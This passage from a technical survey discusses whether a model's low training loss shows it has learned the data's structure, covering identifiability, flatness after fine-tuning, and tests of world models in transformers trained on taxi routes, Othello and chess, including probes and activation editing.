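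Researchers trained small transformers on strings of up to 256 symbols, then gave them impossible prompts of eight symbols. The trained models completed 43.7% of these prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's, while untrained models completed none that way. Two other sets of models received extra training on impossible prompts. The "adversarial" models learned completions with one symbol too many and extrapolated the rule 0% of the time, while the "oracle" models learned balanced completions and extrapolated it 83% of the time. The average held-out losses were 0.0215 for normal training, 0.0223 for adversarial and 0.0199 for oracle. The argument does not require these losses to be exactly equal, because completions of impossible prompts have no weight in the loss.

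If every sequence has nonzero probability, only one distribution achieves the minimum loss exactly. Real models only come close to that minimum, and Reizinger and colleagues define a weaker notion for this case. A property of the source p is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks the property but has a divergence from p of at most ε. Their example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

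The source in this example first draws a hidden concept and then writes a document with a hidden Markov model that depends on the concept. A prompt consists of n question-and-answer pairs, separated by a special delimiter, and a final question. Earlier work had proved that an exact model of such a source gives the right answer once n is large enough. Reizinger and colleagues construct q by copying p everywhere except at the answer to the final question. If the two most probable answers there have probabilities a₁ and a₂, they replace them with (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2. The runner-up is now slightly ahead, so q gives the wrong answer. The divergence satisfies

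KL(p‖q) ≤ log[2/(1 − δ)] · cⁿ,

where c is a constant below 1. The factor cⁿ bounds the probability that an ordinary document happens to have delimiters at exactly the regular intervals of a prompt. If c is 0.5, n is 20 and δ is negligible, the divergence over the whole document is less than a millionth of a nat.

The distribution q fails on prompts with exactly n examples, but after fewer examples it gives the same answers as p. The proof therefore produces a near-perfect model that gives a wrong answer where the loss puts hardly any weight, not one that is unable to learn in context at all. This is the same problem as the rare contexts in the even process.

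Finally, two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and further training can then change their outputs differently. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs abx for an input x. It outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small step of gradient descent on a new example changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same step moves the second model's output about 50 times as far. With squared error, a² + b² is also proportional to the trace of the Hessian at the minimum, a common measure of sharpness, so flatness cannot be inferred from a model's predictions.

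Liu and colleagues found that full-sized transformers can also have the same loss but different weights. They could turn a small transformer into a larger one with identical outputs by duplicating its weights in the right pattern. Training a large transformer from scratch could in principle have produced such a copy, but it produced a flatter solution. They then expanded all their grammar models to the same large size. Among the models with equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 for the one that was originally smallest to 12.6 for the largest, while accuracy on the classification task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

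### Whether ordinary training produces such differences

One objection to the adversarial models is that they were built to fail, whereas ordinary training might reach only a small, well-behaved group of the models that tie. The ties would then matter little in practice. Reizinger and colleagues accept part of this. Nothing in the loss favours rule extrapolation, so they attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some kinds of function rather than others. They suggest that some non-identifiable properties may become identifiable if we consider only the solutions that training can reach.

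For predictions on familiar text, recent evidence supports the objection. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. After the first 2,000 steps, the gap in loss between any two models was nearly the same on every batch of held-out text. For example, a model trained with the optimizer Muon had a loss about 0.07 lower than one trained with Adam, on easy and hard batches alike. The pattern held across different random initial weights and moderate changes of architecture, but not when one model was a twelfth as wide as the other. So if two ordinary models trained on the same data have the same average loss, they probably also have similar losses on most kinds of text in that data.

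Zhang and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing averages over batches, which a difference confined to rare contexts would barely change. The agreement was also weaker on academic papers and computer code than on web text, and it did not clearly appear on random tokens, the study's closest equivalent to an impossible prompt. Internally, the models grew less alike as training went on. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes evidence that separately trained large models tend to learn similar representations, but it also notes that researchers have no single way to measure similarity, so the two findings may not conflict.

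Even normally trained models vary a good deal on impossible prompts. The 43.7% reported by Reizinger and colleagues is an average over 20 such models, whose individual results ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

The objection is weakest for further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long training run, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest held-out loss, 2.6088. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, yet both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The ranking reversed even at 1.0, where the difference in loss was large (a perplexity of about 15.0 instead of 13.6). These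 reversals are exceptions, since Han and colleagues also found that lower loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea of flatness directly. They used an optimizer that steers training toward flat minima by computing each gradient after nudging the weights in the direction that raises the loss. Among 60-million-parameter models with equal pretraining loss, the flatter ones forgot less of their original training when fine-tuned on new data. The researchers then trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, on 50 billion more tokens, either with its original recipe or with the flatness-seeking one. The two versions had almost the same average benchmark score, 43.2 and 42.9, but after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the flatter version's score dropped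 31% less. The benefit did not appear with a music dataset, and the researchers could not say which properties of the new data determine whether flatness helps.

Flatness-seeking optimizers are unusual, but Watts and colleagues saw a similar effect with a standard optimizer when they raised its learning rate above the value that gave the best loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more generally that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimizers produce consistent differences in a model's weights and activations, beyond random noise.

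Differences can appear before any fine-tuning too. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compared ordinary "full-rank" training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer independent directions. Four of the six resulting models with 350 million parameters are shown here, with their scores on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair:

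| Training method | Perplexity | ReCoRD | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fira | 17.40 | 47.0 | 76.2 |
| Full-rank | 19.43 | 45.4 | 79.5 |
| CoLA | 19.58 | 55.5 | 78.2 |
| GaLore | 19.87 | 41.2 | 77.1 |

CoLA and GaLore have nearly the same perplexity but are 14 points apart on reading comprehension (ReCoRD). Fira has by far the lowest perplexity of the six methods and the worst grammar score (BLiMP). Shivagunde and colleagues trained only one model per method and size, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found single benchmarks too noisy to rank similar methods at 150 million parameters, although lower loss did improve accuracy overall. The small differences on BLiMP may well be noise. The ReCoRD result is harder to attribute to noise, because CoLA scored highest at all three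 sizes tested. But CoLA also changes the architecture, so its advantage may come from that rather than from the training procedure.

Shivagunde and colleagues also mixed the weights of models trained with different methods, leaving out CoLA because its weights don't convert to the common format. Somewhere along the straight line between any two models, the loss rose to roughly 2 to 8 above the average of the two ends. They conclude that the methods reach separate regions of weight space. But reordering a network's neurons can create the same kind of rise in loss without changing the network's outputs, so the rise alone doesn't show that the models compute different things.

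None of these language models is at the floor, and nobody knows how far above it they are, so results from them can't confirm the theory of the saturation regime. The results do answer the objection, because routine training choices can produce two models where the one better suited to a given use has the same loss as the other, or a higher loss.

### Listing what the data determine

Reizinger and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular property is identifiable, instead of whether the whole model is, and this is a useful first step before choosing any test. If two models could give the same probability to every text the source can produce and still differ in the property, the data distribution does not determine it, and a low loss is no evidence for it. If any two such models must agree on the property, the next step is to calculate how much lacking it would raise a model's loss,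 as in the previous section, and compare that increase with how far the model's loss is above the floor.

| Property of interest | Does the data distribution determine it? | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions after common contexts | Yes | Held-out loss, if the floor is known |
| Predictions after rare contexts, such as a long run of 1s in the even process | Yes, but a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee them | Examples chosen from those contexts |
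| Completions of prompts the source never produces | No | A stated rule for which completions count as correct |
| The form in which a network stores the state | No | Access to its activations |
| Performance after fine-tuning | No | The fine-tuning itself |
| The effects of an intervention | Not in general, since different causal graphs can have equal likelihood | Data from interventions, or assumptions about the graph |

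The list also affects how to interpret a failure. If a model gives the wrong probability after twenty-one 1s in the even process, it has failed to learn something its data determine, and more data or a better model could correct it. But if a model trained on aⁿbⁿ completes abaa with two more a's, more data from the same source would not help. Someone who needs balanced completions there has to add examples of them, as the oracle training did, or find a model whose inductive bias already favours them. Fine-tuning on a few new examples can measure that bias.

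## Testing whether the model tracks the true state

When researchers know the rules the data follow, they can check a model's output against those rules instead of relying on its loss. The simplest check is the next-token test, which takes the model's most probable next token after each stretch of held-out text and counts how often that token is legal. Models trained on board games or driving directions often score close to 100%.

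Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that such a score can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the true state. They prove that a model recovers a finite automaton exactly if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to all the legal tokens and to no others. But a model can get next tokens nearly right without tracking the states at all.

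Their example is cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 is certain to make a legal move unless some column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible boards have no full column. If the players move at random, the model's failure to track the state would barely affect its loss either, because its errors begin only when a column fills up.

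The next-token test works even worse for the even process. The symbol 1 is legal in both of the process's states, so a model that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score.

### Telling states apart by what can follow

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, explains why looking one token ahead is not enough. Put two histories in the same class if exactly the same continuations, of every length, are legal after both. A finite automaton can describe the language only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. For any two of its states, there is therefore at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. (Causal states come from the same kind of sorting, but they depend on the probabilities of continuations, not just on which are legal.)

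The continuation that separates two states may be long. The interior of a pair of states is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The boundary of state q₁ against state q₂ is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at the last token. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves and boundary sequences between 4 and 30 moves long. A test of the next move alone covers only the interior, so it cannot reveal whether a model has confused the two boards.

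### The compression and distinction scores

A trained network gives every sequence some probability, so Vafa and colleagues need a rule for which continuations a model "accepts" before they can compare its boundaries with the true ones. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

They then sample two histories and find the model's boundary between them, which contains the continuations that the model accepts after the first history but rejects, at the last token, after the second. This gives three scores:

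- **Compression precision** uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.
- **Distinction precision** uses two histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.
- **Distinction recall** uses the same kind of pair. It is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

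Complete boundaries are too large to compute, so for compression the researchers sample 30 full continuations from the model after the first history and check the probability it gives each token after the second. If the model rejects any token, the pair scores 0. More samples could lower a pair's score but never raise it, so the sampled score tends to be too high.

The even process is small enough to work through by hand. From state A, the history 0000 leads back to A, 0001 leads to B, and 0011 leads to A. Suppose the model is the best predictor that uses only the last two symbols. After 01, it gives 1 a probability of 1. After 11, the source could be in either state, so the model gives 0 a probability of 1/3 and accepts both symbols. After 00 or 10, it correctly gives both symbols equal probability. The table shows continuations of up to five symbols that separate the two states.

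| Continuation | Legal from A? | Legal from B? | Accepted after 0000 (A)? | Accepted after 0001 (B)? | Accepted after 0011 (A)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 110 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1110 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11110 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For compression, compare 0011 with 0000, which both lead to A. The model accepts 10 after the first and rejects it after the second, so the pair scores 0. A continuation sampled after 0011 starts with 10 two times in nine, so 30 samples would almost certainly find the error. (Sampling after 0000 instead would find nothing, because the model accepts everything after 0011 that it accepts after 0000.)

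The distinction test compares 0000 with 0001. For strings of up to five symbols, the true boundary of A against B consists of 0, 110 and 11110. Although the model scores 100% on the next-token test, its recall here is only 1/3, because it separates the two histories only by 0. Its precision is 1, because the one difference it finds is real.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to transformers trained on driving directions. They took the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides from 2014 and matched them to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The state is the current intersection and the destination.

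They built three datasets. The first contains the shortest path for each ride, with 2.9 million sequences and 120 million tokens. The second adds simulated traffic, which changes the shortest paths, and has 31 million sequences and 1.7 billion tokens. The third contains random walks between random points, with 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens. The model for the first dataset has 89.3 million parameters, and the models for the other two have 1.5 billion each.

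By ordinary standards the models did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of points were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path. The scores were as follows, where the state probe is a linear probe that names the current intersection:

| Model | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
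|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but for half the states it treats two routes to the same place differently. This failure appears only with longer continuations, and the model's compression score was 100% when the researchers tested just one token ahead.

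Random walks probably helped because they include turns that no sensible driver would take. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa making this point about Othello, where random players reveal "the full set of possible moves, even the bad moves". The random-walk dataset is also much larger, but size can't be the whole explanation. The noisy dataset has 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path one and its model is 17 times larger, yet the two models score about the same.

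The comparison is also somewhat biased against the shortest-path models. Their data never includes legal turns that lead away from the destination. A model that matched the data perfectly would reject such turns and score badly on distinction recall, which counts every legal turn. The data therefore partly explains these models' low recall, but it is a weaker explanation for poor compression scores, because the compression test samples continuations from the model itself.

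### Redrawing the map and adding detours

Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes from each model and reconstructed the street map those routes imply. The algorithm keeps the real intersections and follows the real streets wherever it can. When a route includes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds the street that makes the largest number of the following turns valid. It also limits how long streets can be and how many can leave an intersection. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets.

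A model with a perfect map might lead to an equally inaccurate reconstruction if it made occasional random errors. To check this, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes until their error rate matched the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out random errors as the explanation, but the model could still have the right map and sometimes lose track of its position.

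The detour test is easier to interpret. While a model generates a route, the tester sometimes replaces its chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes when the replacement is random:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
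| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop to 0.69 suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail. Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes would have any. Roughly the same share failed. The test overrides 1% of the moves, although MIT describes it as closing 1% of the streets. The random-walk model does far better, but its success rate falls to 0.51 when the tester makes 75% of the moves and always picks the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

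### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move has to pass. Transcripts list only the squares played, so a model has to infer the colour of every disc to predict which moves are legal.

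Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and one on randomly generated games. Both did well on the next-token test and on probes of the board. The random-game model scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, which shows that a transformer can come very close to recovering the game's structure by this test. The championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With random detours at 10% of moves, 97% of the random-game model's games were still valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

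The championship model's score of zero needs careful interpretation. The researchers took their test positions from random games, which differ greatly from championship play. Also, in games between people, the likely next moves can depend on how the players reached the current board, because an opening full of mistakes suggests weaker players. A perfect predictor of human games could therefore make different predictions after two openings that reach the same board. In randomly generated games, the next move depends only on the board, so the score is a fair test for models of those games.

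The seating puzzles test general language models. Three people sit in three seats, and statements narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. The researchers gave each model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, then asked whether each of five further statements could be true. The model failed if any of its five answers differed between the two sets.

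All eight models could usually solve a fully specified puzzle, with accuracy from 0.77 for Llama-2 (70B) to 1.00 for GPT-4. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. (The paper's text gives the highest compression score as below 40%, but its results table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.) GPT-4 scored only 0.21 for compression, possibly because its answers were unreliable rather than because it tracked the state badly. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, it would agree with itself on all five statements about 21% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

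GPT-4o, a slightly newer model, showed the same gap between single moves and longer sequences. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave it the moves of real chess games and asked it to write down the resulting board. They then sampled sequences of four legal moves from the board it wrote and counted how many were also legal on the true board. The probability of a legal next move stayed near one throughout, but the share of legal four-move sequences fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games (5 moves) to 0.015 for the longest (50 moves).

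The usual ways of comparing boards can miss errors that matter. Harang and colleagues point out that a board with a missing king is over 98% correct square by square but makes no sense as a chess position.

### What a low score means

The compression score is very strict. If the continuations in the taxi test average 40 moves, 30 of them contain 1,200 moves, and rejecting even one of those moves fails the pair. A model that wrongly rejected about one move in 1,700, independently, would fail half its pairs and score 0.50. The score therefore measures whether a model is perfectly consistent over long stretches, and a low score doesn't mean the model is usually wrong.

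It also depends heavily on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other values of ε, using smaller samples. The random-walk model scored:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A high threshold makes the model reject moves because of small differences in probability, while a very low one makes it accept almost any move. No threshold gives perfect scores, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the model has not fully recovered the map. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the model comes much closer to recovering it than you would expect from its headline score of 0.50.

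Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model. They found an accurate internal map and concluded that the model has trouble tracking its position in unfamiliar situations. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, whereas the routes used to redraw the map started 32 moves away. The model's signal for its current position became much weaker on long rides that were still far from their destination, which made up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in this test.

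The same problem explains many of the compression failures. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model failed the compression test on 94 of them, but its activations identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The errors came during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the activations still almost always identified the correct starting position. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the score on the ordinary test rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

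The low score reflects real failures that someone who relied on this model for long routes would see. But it doesn't show that the model has a wrong map. Whether the model has "recovered" Manhattan depends on whether we are testing its internal map or its behaviour over long and unusual routes.

### Searching for a single illegal move

Another approach uses no threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they search for one by having an adversary play chess against the model. At each turn, the adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the most probability to an illegal reply.

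The researchers trained 24 chess models, and none was sound. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. Even an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67%. An opponent that played the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability, as in the adversarial taxi detours, succeeded in only 52%. A model that passes the detour test may therefore still fail against a more effective adversary.

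Models trained on human games seemed more robust, but mostly because they stayed in familiar positions. The adversary beat a model trained on 16 million human games in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

This method needs only a way to check which moves are legal, so it also works for rules that no finite automaton can express, such as balanced brackets. But like every test in this section, it requires knowing the rules. Ordinary prose has no complete list of legal continuations, and nearly any word can follow any other in some context. Checking legality also ignores probability, so a model could accept exactly the right sequences and still be badly wrong about how often each occurs.

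The test also needs many samples when sequences are long. If each move from a model's mistaken board has a 90% chance of also being legal on the true one, a sequence of 20 moves has only a 12% chance. Harang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate such a share directly grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They propose estimating the chance that the sequence stays legal at each step and multiplying the results. In a simplified case, the number of samples then grows only with the square of the length.

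### Changing the training objective

Since ordinary training doesn't require a transformer to store the state in one place, several groups have tried adding that requirement. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network takes the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, and learns to predict the activations at the next position. If both this prediction and the next-token prediction are exact, the activations must form a belief state. The argument is that one could start from the activations at any position, produce a token, update the activations and repeat, without looking at earlier tokens.

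The study trained models on the taxi random walks for six passes through the data, where the original study had used one. It compared this objective with ordinary training and with two others that predict several future tokens, either separately (multi-token) or jointly (joint-token):

| Training objective | Compression precision | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
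| Multi-token | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint-token | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction did best, but ordinary training also beat the original study's 0.50, so longer training may matter as much as the new objective. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller gain in their own comparison, from 0.523 to 0.556. In the table, compression is also a poor guide to how well a model handles detours. Joint-token prediction halved the compression score but still handled detours slightly better than ordinary training.

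On ordinary text, next-latent prediction gave slightly worse perplexity than next-token training, so choosing by perplexity would have ruled out the method that tracked the taxi's state best. Among language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-token training reached a held-out perplexity of 10.52, compared with 10.83 and 10.88 for two versions of next-latent prediction. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was about the same, at 58.8%, 58.8% and 59.2% respectively.

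Predicting several tokens ahead can also teach a model false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E, in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. A model trained to predict the next two tokens from A learns to predict E as the second. Both C and D lead to E, so training strengthens the link from A to D as well as from A to C, although no path in the data goes from A to D. On random graphs, predicting four tokens ahead raised the average probability of these illegal shortcuts from about 0.00003 to 0.0001.

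Their remedy pulls the model's longer-range predictions toward the activations it actually has when it reaches those later steps. On the shortest-path taxi data, the best version raised the compression score only from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 0.692 to 0.733, while distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. These gains are tiny compared with the difference between training on shortest paths and training on random walks, so the training data seems to matter far more than the objective.

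Balogh and Jelasity tried training chess models on the full set of legal moves instead of the single move played. They judge that this helped models trained on random games, but only up to 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Many of these models broke down in longer games, and by the end of play the adversaries had usually beaten them more often than they had beaten the ordinary models. Training the models to also report the board position made little difference.

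A more radical option is to extract explicit rules from the model. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, worked with STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. It describes each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts it makes true or false. Picking up a block, for example, requires an empty hand and leaves the hand full. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 actions, with labels for which actions were possible at each point, and tested them on sequences of up to 200. (One of the five planning domains, a maze, used longer sequences.)

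Standard transformers classified over 99% of the training sequences correctly, but only 24% to 58% of the longer ones. A version with "stick-breaking" attention, which favours the most recent relevant action, got at least 96% right. This kind of attention suits the problem because whether a fact is true depends on the last action that affected it.

The standard transformers had nevertheless learned the rules. Núñez-Molina and colleagues used each network to determine which facts were true after every step of the short training sequences, then worked out each action's requirements and effects from the results. An ordinary planning program using these rules solved at least 98% of new problems. With rules extracted from the same networks on long sequences, the planner usually solved almost none. Like the taxi model, the networks failed to track the state over unfamiliar lengths, so testing them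 only on long sequences would not have shown that they had learned the right rules.

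## Looking for the state inside the model

A test of outputs can miss structure that a network has learned, as happened with the planning networks. Researchers therefore also look for the state in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position to make a prediction. They usually do this with a probe.

### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many sequences and record the activations at one layer. They label each record with the true value of the quantity they are looking for, such as the contents of a square on a board or the force on a planet. Then they fit a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged. They score the probe on records it has not seen. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe usually adds a hidden layer. For continuous quantities,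 the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe explains.

A high score can come from the probe rather than the network. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from activations that only store the moves. One control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. That network's activations still carry the input in scrambled form, so the probe's score on them shows how well it does without anything the network learned.

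Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another control for probes that label words. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so if "walk" draws the label "noun", it is labeled a noun everywhere in the text. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Because a probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing them, selectivity should show how much of its accuracy on the real labels comes from the network. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective, which is a reason to limit a probe's capacity.

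Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The measure is reliable only if the activations can't help with random labels, but activations often identify the word, and the word determines its label.

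Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests placing every score between two reference points. The floor is the best R² anyone could get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best anyone could get from all of it. The useful figure is then

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on an unfamiliar mix of studies. The probe's R² for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop does not show that the network encoded the quantity less well, because the new data also contained less information about it. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the adjusted score, which measures where R² lies between the two, went from 0.78 to 0.82.

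### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study that uses probes to look for a world model. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, with one version trained on championship games and another on 20 million random games. The network received each square as an arbitrary token, with no information about which squares are neighbours. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorized games.

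They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on a network with random weights, so it could not compute the board from scrambled moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe still computed part of the board itself when applied to a trained network.

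Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how Li and colleagues coded the colours. A linear probe trained to classify squares as black, white or empty peaked at 75.0% accuracy. One trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") reached 99.6%. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

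To see why the coding matters, suppose one activation is high when a disc is "mine" and another is high when Black is about to move. The disc is black when both are high or both are low, and no weighted sum of the two can separate those cases from the others. The "mine" coding also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both players.

### Editing the activations

Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Li's own account of the work in The Gradient, illustrates this with a crow that overhears games of Othello and starts calling out legal moves. Finding seeds on the windowsill arranged like the current board would suggest that the crow is tracking the game. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only on the new board, it must be using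 the seeds to choose its moves.

Li and colleagues similarly edited Othello-GPT's activations. They picked a square to change and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations that still reflect the old board. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are the harder test, since the network can't have learned statistics about positions that never occur.

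Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a fixed vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. With such a simple edit, it is hard to argue that the probe was doing the computation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the study to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

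Comparing the directions that two probes find is no substitute for testing them by editing the network's internal state. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants. For one pair of variants, the probe directions were only moderately similar, yet the directions for the ordinary game could edit the network's representation of the other variant's board about as accurately as that variant's own directions.

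Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that chess models use the board a probe reads from them. One of their adversaries chose the legal move that would make the probe's board most wrong. If the model's predictions relied on that board, this should have been a good way to force illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 54% of games, while playing random moves did so in 67%. They conclude that the decoded board plays no causal part in most of their models' predictions. But their probes read only the last layer, where the board may be left over from earlier computation, so the result doesn't rule out a board that the middle layers use.

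### One board or many local rules

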